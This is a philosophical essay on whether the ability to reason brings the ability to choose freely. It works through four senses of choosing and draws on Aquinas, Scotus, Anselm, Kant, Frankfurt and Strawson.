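# Does the ability to think bring the ability to choose?

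## What does it mean to say that thinking brings choosing?

Philosophers have long defended versions of the claim that anyone who can think about their own existence can choose for themselves. Thomas Aquinas traced free choice to reason, Immanuel Kant held that a rational being has to regard itself as free when it acts, and the contemporary philosopher Christine Korsgaard ties human freedom to the ability to step back from an impulse and look at it. Most people believe something similar without studying philosophy. They blame a guest who eats the last of the cake but forgive a dog that does the same, and if asked why, they will probably answer that the guest knew what he was doing.

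In *Reflection and Responsibility*, Hieronymi (2013) describes the common view that people, because they are self-aware, can examine their own thoughts and actions and change them as they want, while simpler creatures cannot. Hieronymi then argues that this view is badly confused. Whether it is confused depends a good deal on what "thinking" and "choosing" mean, and "choosing" in particular covers things that have little in common.

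Thinking, or reasoning, is moving from some thoughts to others because the first seem to support the second. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) imagines a habitual depressive in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" regularly sets off the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought causes the second, but he infers nothing, because he doesn't take his own enjoyment as evidence of anyone's suffering. Someone who remembers that it rained in the night and concludes that the streets are wet does make an inference, because she takes the conclusion to follow. Boghossian limits his account to reasoning about what to believe and sets aside practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do. His definition therefore doesn't rule out a reasoner that never decides on anything.

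Reflection is thinking about oneself, including one's own beliefs, desires and existence. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, Locke used the word a little more narrowly, to mean the mind noticing its own operations. For example, people reflect when they wonder why they always expect rain, but not when they work out that the streets are wet.

### Four senses of choosing

Take a teacher who is deciding whether to leave her job.

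The weakest sense of choosing is *selection*, in which a process settles on one of several options that it represents. The teacher has two letters in her drafts folder, one accepting next year's timetable and one resigning. If she tosses a coin to decide which letter to send, and sends it, that is enough for selection. A system can select purely by executing, that is, by carrying out steps that a rule fixes, whether or not it weighs anything as it does so.

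Some philosophers would not call that choosing. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser use the word only when a difference in preferences determines what a person takes. When the preferences are symmetrical, they call it "picking". Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* gives examples from the grocery store and even the voting booth. Ullmann-Margalit quotes Leibniz as saying that there can be no choice between absolutely indifferent things. She adds that picking can involve high stakes, as long as the reasons are equally balanced. Stone's *The Concept of Picking* distinguishes picking from acting on brute desire, following a hunch and tossing a coin. All of these can be ways of selecting, since each can end with a person taking one option and leaving the others.

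*Reasoned choice* is selection that depends on the chooser's own assessment of reasons for and against the options. The teacher now weighs her pension and her colleagues against a ninety-minute commute and a head teacher she can't stand, and resigns because the commute and the head teacher seem to her to matter more. Had she judged the commute bearable, she would have stayed. If she would have resigned whatever reasons she found for and against it, her choice was not a reasoned one. Her reasons needn't be good, or even true. As Hieronymi uses the term, a person's reasons are the considerations that the person took to count in favour of acting, when taking them that way helps explain the action. If the teacher leaves because she believes a false rumour that the school is closing, the closure is still her reason.

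Reasons can also narrow a choice without settling it. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose (2025)* discusses "Hard Cases", in which there are reasons for each of several options, but comparing those reasons doesn't determine which option to take. Career decisions seem to be natural examples. The teacher might reason her way from five options down to two and then simply pick one.

In *reflective choice* the chooser can also question and revise the motives it acts on. Suppose the teacher notices that she wants the new post mostly to impress her father. She asks whether she wants to be guided by that wish, decides that she doesn't, and finds the new post less attractive. The classic treatment of this ability is a 1971 paper by Harry Frankfurt, which course notes from Pomona College quote at length. Frankfurt granted that some other animals make choices and even seem to deliberate, but he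 thought only humans could form second-order desires, which are desires about which desires to have. Someone who wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act has what he called a second-order volition. He called a creature with desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton". A wanton may be perfectly rational about getting what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on. A rational wanton therefore has reasoned choice without reflective choice. Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who hates his craving and takes the drug anyway, also falls short of reflective choice, because he can question his motive but cannot revise it.

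Reflective choice comes close to what philosophers call autonomy, or self-government, which means acting on principles or aims that are one's own, though how close is disputed. O'Shea, in *Autonomy and Orthonomy*, reports an objection by Philip Pettit and Michael Smith that a second-order desire has no special authority, because it may itself be a hang-up or a product of conditioning. The teacher's wish to stop living for her father could have come from a self-help book. O'Shea defends the view that a person is self-governing when she is responsive to reasons, which harmony between her higher and lower desires doesn't ensure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, philosophers widely agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten self-government but disagree about why.

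The strongest sense is *ultimate authorship*, in which the chooser is the final source of the aims and character from which it chooses. In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Strawson (1994) argues that nobody has this. To choose how to be, in a conscious and reasoned way, a person must already have some principles of choice, P1, such as preferences, values or ideals. To be the author of the result, she must also have chosen P1, which required earlier principles, P2, and so on without end. The teacher dropped her wish to impress her father because she cares about living honestly. If she chose to care about honesty, she did so because of something else she cared about, and the series starts with her heredity and early upbringing, which she did not choose. Strawson accepts that people change themselves, but denies that they can do it in a way that makes them ultimately responsible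 for how they turn out.

### Three strengths of the claim

"Thinking brings choosing" can also be a stronger or a weaker claim about how the two go together.

The claim that thinking brings choosing may mean only that thinking usually comes with choosing. We could support this by observing animals, children and adults to see whether the better reasoners are also the better choosers. A few exceptions would not refute it.

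The claim that thinking brings choosing may mean that thinking cannot exist without choosing. A single thinker that could not choose would disprove this, and no amount of observation could prove it. Even if every animal ever studied had both abilities, that might be because both helped animals find food and avoid being eaten, and we could not infer that a thinker with a different history would have both. Someone who believes the connection is necessary has to argue from what thinking is.

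Or it may mean that a thinker cannot help seeing itself as choosing, which is a claim about experience. In Strawson's example, you are about to buy a cake with your last ten-pound note when you see someone collecting for Oxfam on the steps of the shop. You stop, and it seems completely clear that what you do next is up to you. Strawson says this impression survives even if you believe that the past has already determined what you will do, and even if you accept his regress argument. He also insists that being unable to think of ourselves in any other way would not make us free in the strongest sense. He leaves open whether every sophisticated, self-conscious reasoner must experience choice like this.

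Evidence for one of these claims is therefore not always evidence for the others. A proof that thinking cannot exist without choosing would establish that the two usually go together, but finding that they usually go together would not prove that thinking requires choosing. Nor would such a proof show whether thinkers see themselves as choosing, since a small child may choose all day without ever thinking "I am choosing". Even if every thinker did have that thought, they might all be wrong.

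Each strength of the claim can be combined with each sense of "choosing", which gives a dozen distinct claims. Some are easy to assess. The claim that thinking usually comes with selection is nearly a platitude. The claim that thinking cannot exist without ultimate authorship is false if Strawson is right that such authorship is impossible, because people do think. The interesting disputes are mostly about reasoned and reflective choice.

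### The argument in steps

Behind the claim in its stronger forms there is usually an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. A thinker can represent its own motives.
2. What it represents, it can question.
3. A question leaves more than one answer open.
4. Settling the question is choosing.

So a thinker can choose. Each step sounds harmless, and each takes something for granted.

Step 1 requires thinkers to be able to reflect on their own motives, which the definition of thinking doesn't guarantee. Boghossian describes a boy, Luke, playing hide-and-seek with his friend Drew. Luke sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree, thinks that Drew wouldn't have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, and concludes that Drew must be behind the hedge. Luke is reasoning, but Boghossian doubts that a child needs beliefs about his own beliefs to do it. A defender of the argument can restrict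 it to beings that do reflect, as the plain form of the claim already does by mentioning thinking about one's own existence. But a being can know that it exists without knowing why it acts. People can be sincerely mistaken about their own reasons, and a thinker that misrepresents its motives will question the wrong ones.

For step 2, noticing a motive has to bring the ability to ask whether it is a good one. Frankfurt's wanton might notice its desires and never ask whether they are good. The thinker also has to hold off acting on the motive while she asks. In later editions of the *Essay*, Locke gave people this power to hold off acting while they consider which action would do the most good. As the University of Western Ontario's *Locke, Essay II.xxi* explains, the pause can change what moves a person by making her more uneasy about a distant good she lacks than about her present discomfort.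 Locke called this ability to suspend desire "the hinge on which turns the liberty of intellectual Beings", a phrase commentators have had trouble with, according to *Locke's Finely Spun Liberty (2003)*.

Step 3 depends on what "open" means. Someone who wonders whether 391 is prime has two answers open to her in the sense that she doesn't yet know which is right. Only one was ever correct, and she finds it when she notices that 391 is 17 times 23. If "open" means only this, the step is hard to dispute, but it may not show that she has much freedom. If it means that a thinker could really reach either conclusion, the step is a substantial claim about the world.

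The same example is a problem for step 4, because nobody would say that she *chose* 391 not to be prime. The step holds only if the question is about what to do or which motive to act on. Hieronymi also points out that being able to reflect on a thing doesn't give anyone control over it, and recalls a creature Kant imagined, which contemplates its happy state while instinct controls its movements. So the thinker must be an agent, meaning a system that pursues goals in light of what it represents as true, and its answers must affect its actions.

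It is also unclear whether settling a question is free enough to count as choosing. Hieronymi describes a person who would gladly intend to marry, because the intention would delight his partner, as long as no wedding followed. He cannot form that intention. People can act for any reason that they think makes the action worth doing, but they can intend only for reasons that seem to them to favour the action itself. Similarly, people cannot believe something just because believing it would win them a bet. Someone who thinks choosing requires the discretion people have over their actions will deny that settling a question is always choosing. Hieronymi instead drops the requirement of discretion and treats settling a question as the basic activity for which people are responsible.

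If all four steps hold, they lead to reflective choice but not to ultimate authorship, since a thinker could question one motive after another by standards it never chose.

### Free will and determinism

The stronger reading of "open" in step 3 leads into the debate about free will. Free will is the control over action that a chooser needs for the choice to be up to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018) describes it as a particular capacity of rational agents to choose among alternatives, and adds that the debate is over which capacity this is.

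Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) separates two worries about determinism. The first is that if the past and the laws allow only one future, a teacher who resigned could not have stayed. The second is that if conditions sufficient for her resignation existed before she was born, she is not its ultimate source. The worries are distinct because a person might have real alternatives and still not be the ultimate source of what she does.

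Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist even if determinism is true. For Thomas Hobbes, a person is free when nothing stops her from doing what she has the will to do. A teacher whose decision to leave was determined meets that condition if nobody forced her. Later compatibilists added that she could have stayed, in the sense that she would have stayed if she had wanted to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample to that analysis. Danielle is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog, and when her father offers her a blond puppy and a black one, she picks up the black one. The analysis implies that she could have picked up the blond one, because she would have if she had wanted to. But she could not want to, so that option was never available to her. Many compatibilists since Frankfurt have replied that free will, or at least moral responsibility,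 doesn't require alternatives.

Others hold that free will needs indeterminism. Those who also believe that people have free will, and that determinism is therefore false, are called libertarians, in a sense unrelated to politics. Robert Kane, whose view Strawson discusses, locates freedom in difficult decisions, typically between duty and desire, where a person makes an effort of will and nothing beforehand settles the outcome. The standing objection is that this makes the decision partly a matter of luck. If it was partly chance that the teacher's effort led her to resign, it is hard to see how that chance makes the decision any more hers.

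Sceptics about free will think that people don't have it. Hard determinists think so because they believe that determinism is true and rules out free will, while hard incompatibilists such as Derk Pereboom argue that the kind of indeterminism available wouldn't give people free will either. Sceptics are a minority among philosophers, according to PhilPapers' *Free will skepticism*. Their claim is also narrower than it sounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), they reject "basic desert", the idea that people deserve praise or blame simply for having done what they did, apart from any good that praising or blaming might do. A sceptic can still ask the teacher why she resigned, expect her to have reasons, and agree that she thought hard about her motives and changed them.

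## Why would reason bring free choice?

The best-known argument that reason brings free choice comes from Thomas Aquinas in the thirteenth century. He took much of his account of choice from Aristotle, though Aristotle did not think reason was enough.

### Aristotle on deliberation

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls an action voluntary when it originates in the agent and the agent knows the circumstances. Children and animals act voluntarily in this sense, but they don't choose, and neither does an adult who acts on the spur of the moment, because choosing requires deliberating first.

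Aristotle thinks that people deliberate only about what they can bring about by their own efforts. No Spartan, for example, deliberates about the best constitution for the Scythians. He also thinks that people deliberate about means and never about ends. A doctor takes for granted that he is to heal the patient, and asks how. If several treatments would work, he looks for the easiest and best. If only one would, he asks how to bring it about, and keeps working backwards until he arrives at something he can do now. If he runs into something impossible, he gives up. Otherwise he comes to want to do the thing he has arrived at, and Aristotle defines choice as this "deliberate desire of things in our own power".

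Aristotle holds that choice requires desire as well as thought. "Intellect itself, however, moves nothing," he writes, adding that only intellect which aims at an end does. A doctor who knows that a drug lowers fever won't give it to anyone unless he wants somebody's fever to come down. So on Aristotle's account, a being that thought but wanted nothing would never choose. David Hume later argued that reason alone can never motivate an action. Anyone who argues that thinking brings choosing has to show, or assume, that thinkers always want something.

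### The stone, the sheep and the human being

Aquinas defines the will as rational appetite, which is desire for what a person understands to be good (Hoffmann and Michon, 2017, *Aquinas on Free Will and Intellectual Determinism*). He therefore assumes that rational beings have desires, and he has to show that reason makes them free in what they do about those desires.

In *The Summa Theologica* (1947 edition), Aquinas first argues that advice, commands, rewards and punishments would be useless without free choice. This is not very persuasive, since advice might work by helping to determine what people do. His main argument compares three cases.

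Aquinas argues that human beings must have free choice simply because they are rational. A stone falls without judging anything. A sheep judges that a wolf is something to run from, but it does so by instinct. Human beings also judge what to avoid and what to pursue, but they do so by comparing considerations. When people reason about contingent matters, which could turn out either way, they can argue to opposite conclusions, as they do in debates and persuasive speeches. What to do on a particular occasion is a contingent matter, so a person's judgment about it is not limited to one answer. Aquinas concludes that human beings really are free, whereas Kant would later ask how a rational being has to regard itself.

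Aquinas's evidence about animals is thin. In *Question Twenty-Four* of his disputed questions on truth, he cites swallows, which all build the same kind of nest, and bees, which make nothing except honeycombs. His argument doesn't depend on these examples, though. If some animals do compare options, then by the same reasoning they have free choice too.

Aquinas answers the objection that God moves the human will by saying that a free being need not be the first cause of its own movement, so he is not arguing for ultimate authorship. He also holds that people desire happiness by nature and have no free choice about that. But he seems to want more than reasoned choice. Hoffmann and Michon argue that free choice, in his sense, requires alternatives that stay open given the state of the entire universe.

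### Two good arguments and one physician

Hoffmann and Michon describe an army physician who can either stay with her patients or go where she would be of more use to the army. Suppose she is treating a badly wounded man when she hears that a station ten miles away has lost its only doctor. She can reason that she ought to look after the man who depends on her and can do this only by staying, so she should stay. She can also reason that she ought to go where she can save the most lives, which is the other station, so she should go. Neither argument contains a mistake, and she cannot act on both.

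If our physician had only one aim, a calculation might settle what she should do. Hoffmann and Michon accept that a physician who drops a plan to amputate because she has found a less invasive way to save the patient may have reasons that necessitate her decision. They call these contrastive reasons, meaning reasons for doing one thing rather than another. Our physician has a reason to stay and a reason to go, but unless she can rank her duty to the patient against her duty to the army, she has no reason to stay *rather than* go.

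The two arguments show that the physician's reasons don't settle whether she goes or stays, but it doesn't yet follow that she can do either, because something else might settle it. Perhaps she goes because the messenger in front of her looks terrified, and she would always have gone with such a messenger there. In that case she could not have stayed, even though both arguments are as good as before. Or perhaps a random event in her brain tips her towards going, and her decision is open to the same complaint about luck as the ones Kane describes.

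Aquinas's comparison with persuasive speeches illustrates the gap. A jury that hears two good advocates may go either way, in the sense that there is a strong case for each verdict, but this particular jury may still always believe whoever spoke last. Contingent matters also include much that nobody chooses. A forecaster may find good arguments for both rain and sunshine tomorrow, but that gives her no choice about the weather and probably none about which forecast she finds more convincing.

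*Question Twenty-Four* contains a better argument. Aquinas writes there that people can judge their own judgments, while animals do not, because people understand what an end is and how a means relates to it. The physician can ask whether "go where I can save the most lives" is a good principle for a doctor with a man on the table. This brings Aquinas close to reflective choice. Scott MacDonald, whose reading Hoffmann and Michon discuss, uses the passage to defend Aquinas. He argues that the physician could have judged her own judgment differently, so she could have reached a different judgment and made a different choice. But this doesn't explain why she could have judged her own judgment differently. If her upbringing and the messenger's face can fix her judgment, they can presumably also fix what she thinks of it.

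### Does the verdict compel?

Some of Aquinas's early critics, including Henry of Ghent, thought that his theory left no room for free choice. Aquinas held that people choose only what they judge to be good, and in several places he ties their choice strictly to their final judgment. Once the physician has concluded that, all things considered, she should go, she chooses to go. But people don't control what they find convincing. If her judgment settles her choice and she doesn't control her judgment, she doesn't control her choice either. Hoffmann and Michon call this problem intellectual determinism.

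They answer, on Aquinas's behalf, that practical reasoning is defeasible, which means that new information can undo a good inference. New information can't undo a valid deduction. If all whales are mammals and this animal is a whale, then it is a mammal, whatever else is true. But suppose someone needs to get to New York quickly and concludes that she should fly, because flying is the fastest way. Then she remembers that she also wants to save money, and decides to drive. If it occurs to her that she ought to spend more time with her family, she may stay at home. None of her original premises was false. Aquinas says something similar about health and pleasure. What is good for one may not be good for the other, so a person can always think of a thing in a way that makes it less attractive. On this view, a person is never compelled by her conclusion about what to do, because she can add a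 premise or drop one.

Defeasibility alone can't fully explain why reason would bring free choice. Forecasts are defeasible too, and a forecaster who predicts rain will take it back when a new satellite image comes in, but that doesn't make her free to predict whatever she likes. A traveller who happens to remember her bank balance drives to New York, while one who doesn't remember it flies, and perhaps neither controls whether she remembers.

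Hoffmann and Michon add that something has to bring deliberation to a stop, because practical reasoning has no fixed list of ends and people often cannot rank the ends they have. They think the person herself stops it, by giving one set of reasons more weight than another. Further reasoning can't do this, because it would itself need something to stop it, and they don't think that for Aquinas it happens by chance. They concede that nothing fully explains why she settles on the reasons she does, and that Aquinas never makes the point about weighting explicitly. If someone objects that such a choice would be irrational, they can reply that the physician acts for a reason whichever option she chooses. But her freedom now depends on a power to settle which reasons carry more weight, and the argument about the stone and the sheep never established that she has this power.

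Robert Pasnau reads Aquinas without this extra power. On his reading, the entire state of the universe, including a person's higher-level beliefs and desires, makes one choice inevitable. People differ from sheep because they can check an immediate judgment against those beliefs and desires. Hoffmann and Michon object that Aquinas contrasts human freedom with the merely conditional freedom he allows animals. A sheep, on their account of Aquinas, can run or stand still, but it cannot stand still when it sees a wolf. They may well be right about the texts. Pasnau's version is easier to defend as philosophy, because a creature that compares reasons and acts on the comparison clearly has reasoned choice. But his version would leave the physician with only one thing she could do at the moment of decision.

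### Scotus on intellect and will

John Duns Scotus, a Franciscan who taught at Oxford and Paris around 1300, thought Aquinas was wrong about where freedom comes from. He distinguished natural powers, which act in one way whenever the conditions are right, from free powers, which can act or refrain under the same conditions. Fire's power to burn dry straw is natural, and Scotus thought the intellect was a natural power too. Someone who understands what a whole and a part are cannot help seeing that the whole is greater than the part, and someone who has noticed that 391 is 17 times 23 cannot go on believing that it is prime. She can stop thinking about arithmetic, but Scotus held that she does this with her will, which is the only power that can act or refrain.

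Aquinas could accept much of this. He never claimed that people are free to reject a proof, and his argument was about matters where no proof is available. But a follower of Scotus will say that the intellect is no freer in those matters, because when the evidence is mixed, the evidence still determines how much a person doubts, and she doesn't choose it.

Scotus also disagreed with Aquinas about when a person must have options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Duns Scotus*, Aquinas seems to spread them over time. A person sees one thing as good now and wills it, and later she may see another as good and will that. Scotus required that she be able to will another thing at the very moment she wills the first. The physician who decides to go must be able, at that moment, to decide to stay, even if she still judges that she should go. This kind of freedom does not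 simply follow from the ability to think, and being able to change one's mind later would not provide it.

Everyday experience seems to favour Scotus, since people conclude that they ought to go to bed and then watch another episode. Hoffmann and Michon set out Aquinas's explanation, using his example of fornication. The person who gives in has two principles in mind, one that forbids the act and one that says everything pleasurable is to be enjoyed, and she acts on a conclusion drawn from the second. On this account, the person who stays up has, for the moment, concluded that she should watch another episode. It is hard to see how she could tell by introspection whether she defied her final judgment or replaced it.

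### Anselm's angel

Scotus borrowed a thought experiment from Anselm of Canterbury to show that intellect and desire are not enough for freedom. Anselm had used it some two centuries earlier in a dialogue about how the devil came to sin. As *Anselm's 'On the Fall of the Devil' and the Will for Happiness* (2013) recounts, the Teacher in the dialogue asks the Student whether an angel that God created with only the will for happiness could will anything else.

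Anselm thought that the ability to think does not bring the ability to choose. He argued that an angel could not give itself its first aim, because, as *Gradations of Volition in St. Anselm's Philosophical Psychology* quotes him, "what wills nothing cannot move itself to will". Every created will therefore has to start from an inclination that it did not choose. An angel with only one such inclination follows it necessarily and deserves neither praise nor blame for doing so, even if the inclination is toward justice. In Anselm's story, God gives the angels a will for justice and a will for happiness, and the devil falls by abandoning justice for the sake of happiness.

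In Scotus's version, as Moral Apologetics reports in its summary of *John Hare's God's Command*, the angel has an affection for advantage but none for justice. We can imagine it cleverly working out what would benefit it most, and wanting exactly that. Schumacher (2024), in *The Two-Wills Theory in the Franciscan Tradition*, translates the passage where Scotus explains what the angel lacks. A merely intellectual appetite would incline as strongly as possible towards the best thing the intellect presents. A free will "can hold itself back", either from willing the thing at all or from willing it so intensely, and the affection for justice lets it do so. Schumacher argues that Scotus owed this idea more to earlier Franciscans than to Anselm, for whom freedom was the power to keep one's will upright for the sake of uprightness itself.

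If such an angel is possible, a being can reason very well and never be able to do anything other than what it does. That would refute the claim that thinking cannot exist without freedom in Scotus's sense, but not the claim that thinking brings reasoned choice, because the angel compares its options and would have taken a different one if it had judged that one more advantageous. It does seem to lack reflective choice. It could notice that it always wants its own advantage and ask whether this is a good way to be, but it could only answer by the standard of advantage. *Gradations of Volition* suggests that a creature attracted only to happiness might still be the source of its decisions about which form of happiness to seek, though it would never have "much of a choice".

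A follower of Aquinas can deny that the angel is possible. Aquinas thought that human beings, too, will happiness necessarily, but he didn't conclude that they lack free choice. In *The Will Of The Angels*, he argues that angels have free will because they have intellect. An angel that understands what happiness is will see that ordinary goods fall short of it, and it can turn any of them down by attending to what is wrong with it. The thought of another good can check its desire for the first, so it doesn't need a second affection. An angel that could not hold back from some particular good would be more like the sheep.

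Thomists also attack the idea of holding back. *The Angelic Will*, a chapter on the disagreement between Aquinas and Scotus, gives their principle that nobody can prefer a thing here and now without judging it better here and now. Without that judgment to guide it, they say, liberty would be indistinguishable from impulse. An angel that holds back for a reason gets that reason from its intellect, and it is hard to see why anyone would want the ability to hold back for no reason.

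Scotus can reply that an angel with affections for both advantage and justice has a reason to follow either, so it acts for a reason whichever it follows. Its reasons do not explain why it follows one and not the other. Hoffmann and Michon end up saying almost the same about the physician on Aquinas's behalf.

The Thomist's first answer also depends on whether the angel faces goods that it cannot rank, as the physician perhaps does, and the story leaves this open. If the angel could correctly rank every good by how much that good would add to its happiness, and one always came out on top, it would still want that one most, however long it thought about the drawbacks.

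## Must a being that reasons regard itself as free?

Aquinas and Scotus disagreed about what makes human beings free, but each thought he was describing a power that they really have. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysic of Morals* (1785; 2005 edition), Kant tried to rely on a weaker claim. He argued that a rational being has to think of itself as free when it acts, and that for the purposes of morality this is as good as being free.

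### Kant's argument

By a "will" Kant means a rational being's ability to make things happen. His argument takes up a couple of paragraphs and goes roughly like this:

1. Someone who is reasoning cannot knowingly take direction from outside her reason about how to judge.
2. So she must regard her reason as the author of the principles by which she judges.
3. In a being with a will, reason also produces actions.
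4. So a rational being with a will must regard itself as free when it acts. It can act only "under the idea of freedom".
5. So it is free "in a practical respect".

The important word in step 1 is "knowingly". Suppose a juror concludes that the defendant is guilty and then realises that she only thinks so because she is hungry and wants to go home. Hunger can influence a juror who doesn't notice it. But once she believes that hunger determined her conclusion, she can't still regard it as her judgment of the evidence and has to attribute it to an impulse.

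Step 2 is more modest than it sounds, at least as Reath (2019) reads it in *Autonomy and the Idea of Freedom*. The basic standards of any kind of reasoning come from the nature of that reasoning. Anyone trying to find out what happened, such as a juror, is thereby committed to going by the evidence. Witnesses give the juror facts, but she has to apply the standards herself to decide how much weight those facts deserve. She takes herself to be applying them correctly, and if she discovers a bias, she is committed to correcting for it. It is hard to see how anybody could reason without claiming this modest kind of freedom.

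For Kant, being free "in a practical respect" means being subject to the laws that go with freedom, above all the moral law, which tells people to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. He says in a footnote that he wants to avoid having to prove theoretically that anyone is free. He claims instead that whatever laws would bind a really free being also bind a being that can't act without thinking of itself as free. Suppose a man has promised to repay a loan on Friday and has started to wonder whether he has free will. He won't settle that question by Friday, but he has to decide whether to pay, and while he is deciding he regards the matter as up to him. Kant thinks the duty to pay therefore holds for him just as it would if someone had proved that he was free. Being free in this sense leaves open whether the man could really have done anything else.

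Korsgaard reads Kant as saying that people must choose as if they were free, whatever they believe about determinism. Tenenbaum, in *The Idea of Freedom and Moral Cognition in Groundwork III*, objects that this would not establish Kant's conclusion, because having to act as if something were true doesn't commit a person to everything that would follow if it were. Someone who plays tennis against Roger Federer has to play as if she could win, or she is hardly playing. If she believed she could win, she would be foolish to turn down a bet that costs ten dollars and pays a million if she does. But she knows she will lose, so she can rationally turn it down.

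Tenenbaum prefers to read "the idea of freedom" as the ideal of letting reason alone determine what one does, without influence from desire. People can be guided by an ideal that they never live up to. This reading avoids the objection to Kant, but it also implies that he was never trying to prove the moral law from the fact that we are free.

### From judging to acting

Step 3 introduces a will, but the argument doesn't show that a being that reasons must have one. Kant admits this shortly afterwards, when he writes that we have to presuppose freedom *if* we want to think of a being as rational and as conscious of causing its own actions.

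According to *Some hope for Kant's Groundwork III* (Saunders, 2021), many commentators have followed Dieter Henrich in thinking that the argument fails here. Henry Allison explains why the gap is a problem. A person who doubts whether she can think is already thinking, so her doubt defeats itself. But she can doubt whether her thinking ever makes her do anything without contradicting herself. She might reason every morning about whether to have toast or porridge, and conclude that she should have porridge, when instinct would have moved her hand to the oats anyway.

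Saunders replies that Kant doesn't have to remove every conceivable doubt. Saunders believes there is a fridge in his kitchen. It might be gone, but he has no reason to worry about this unless there has been a spate of fridge thefts and a suspicious-looking van is parked outside. He thinks we do have one real reason to doubt that we have wills, because the laws of nature may determine everything people do. Kant's answer was transcendental idealism, the doctrine that we know the world only as it appears to us, so that causal laws can govern appearances without governing things as they are in themselves. Saunders argues that if this theory or another leaves room for freedom, our experience of reasoning and acting on our reasoning entitles us to think that we have wills.

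This may be a fair defence of Kant, who was writing for human beings who wondered whether morality could apply to them. It is less useful for showing that thinking brings the ability to choose, because the evidence for a will is now the experience of acting, which a being that only thought would not have. Saunders also accepts that the defence depends on a demanding condition, that some libertarian kind of freedom is possible.

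Even if we grant the will, step 4 moves from freedom in judging to freedom in acting. Our juror may weigh the evidence correctly, decide that she ought to vote to acquit, and then vote to convict because she is afraid of the foreman. She can follow reasons when she works out what is true, but this doesn't show that she can follow them when she acts.

Reath offers a repair, based on a later passage of the *Groundwork*. Scientists look for a single system of laws that would cover everything, and Kant thinks no observation could have given them that aim, so it must come from reason itself. People therefore have at least one ability guided by ends and principles that it generates itself. This gives some support for supposing that their will works the same way. Reath says that this is "not a bad argument" but finds it inconclusive, which seems right. It is an argument from analogy, and a person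 could direct her own enquiries well while fear and appetite controlled the rest of her life.

Allison has a further worry, which Saunders also discusses, about an agent whose desires never cause her to act but who can choose only among the things she desires. She might freely prefer fame to money, but she could not do anything simply because it was right. She would be free in one sense, yet the moral law would require something she couldn't do. Saunders answers that we have no good reason to think human beings are like this. Someone who pays into a pension because she will be old one day presumably wants to be comfortable then, but perhaps we credit her with that desire only because the thought of old age moved her to pay. If considerations can move people this way in ordinary life, they can presumably do so in moral matters too. Saunders concedes that an agent like Allison's is still possible.

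### The perfect calculator

Kant himself later described such an agent. In a footnote to *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason* (2013 edition), which he published eight years after the *Groundwork*, he writes that if a being has reason, it doesn't follow that it can act on reason alone, at least not "as far as I can see".

He asks us to consider a being that reasons extremely well but needs a desire for something before it will act. It uses all its intelligence to work out which set of incentives is strongest in total and how to get what it wants, and it never suspects that there is a moral law. If offered a bribe, it would always correctly weigh the money against the risk of getting caught and the discomforts of prison, but the thought that taking bribes is wrong would not occur to it.

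This being resembles Anselm's angel, which wanted only happiness. Like the angel, it makes reasoned choices, and it may even make some reflective ones. For example, if it noticed that its taste for gambling was costing it too much, it could try to get rid of the taste. But it can criticise a desire only by asking how well that desire fits with its other desires.

A being that calculated how to act on its incentives, but was unaware of the moral law, would have to regard its calculations as its own and as correct. But it would have no reason to think that it could ever act against the strongest set of incentives, because, according to Kant, we learn only from the moral law that such incentives don't control our will. It could therefore reason and act without regarding itself as free in the sense that matters to Kant.

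That is hard to reconcile with the argument of the *Groundwork*, unless the calculator doesn't count as having a will. Saunders points out that Kant uses "will" to mean sometimes the ability to act on principles, which the calculator has, and sometimes the ability to act on principles because they could hold for everyone, which it lacks. If Kant meant the second, his argument survives, but the connection between having a will and being free holds very nearly by definition.

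Kant thought that we learn we are free only through our awareness of the moral law. Suppose an employer tells a clerk to sign a false statement. Her salary, her fear of a scene and her loyalty to her colleagues all give her reason to sign, and she may well do so. But if she is aware that she ought to refuse, whatever the consequences, she will judge that she can refuse. She could not have learned this by weighing her incentives, because she would only have found out which were strongest. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* of 1788, which Tenenbaum quotes, Kant says that without the moral law we would never think ourselves justified in assuming freedom.

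Saunders notes that Kant called this awareness of the law undeniable, although people can deny it. A sceptic may say that the clerk's obligation only feels unconditional, and that she feels it because of how her parents raised her. A compatibilist may accept that she ought to refuse, and therefore can, but add that "can" means only that she would refuse if she cared enough about the truth. Neither has to agree that the clerk has the kind of freedom Kant had in mind.

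Commentators disagree about whether Kant changed his mind. Saunders thinks Kant gave up an argument from reason alone, and that it was a better argument than most people suppose. Tenenbaum thinks Kant never offered one. On either view, Kant's writings from 1788 on do not support the claim that reasoning is enough to reveal that we are free.

### Does denying free will refute itself?

Some philosophers have tried to argue more directly from reasoning to freedom, claiming that anyone who gives reasons for rejecting free will has already assumed it.

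The Greek philosopher Epicurus remarked that someone who says everything happens by necessity can't criticise a person who disagrees, because on his own view the disagreement does too. As it stands, this argument is easy to answer. The necessitarian can still say that his opponent is mistaken, and hope that his criticism will help change the opponent's mind.

Joseph Boyle, Germain Grisez and Olaf Tollefsen gave a much more elaborate version of this argument in *Free Choice* (1976). Anyone who argues against free choice is telling an audience that it ought to accept this conclusion over the alternative, although nothing compels it to. According to them, this "ought" makes sense only if the audience can freely choose whether to comply. They conclude that those who reject free choice either presuppose what they deny or have no right to tell anyone what to believe.

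Kant also used an argument of this kind, in a review of a book by a fatalist named Schulz. In a passage Reath quotes, Kant says that even the most convinced fatalist has assumed "in the depths of his soul" that he can form his judgments on objective grounds, and that they aren't merely the product of causes in him that might later change. Without that assumption, he could not regard himself as reasoning.

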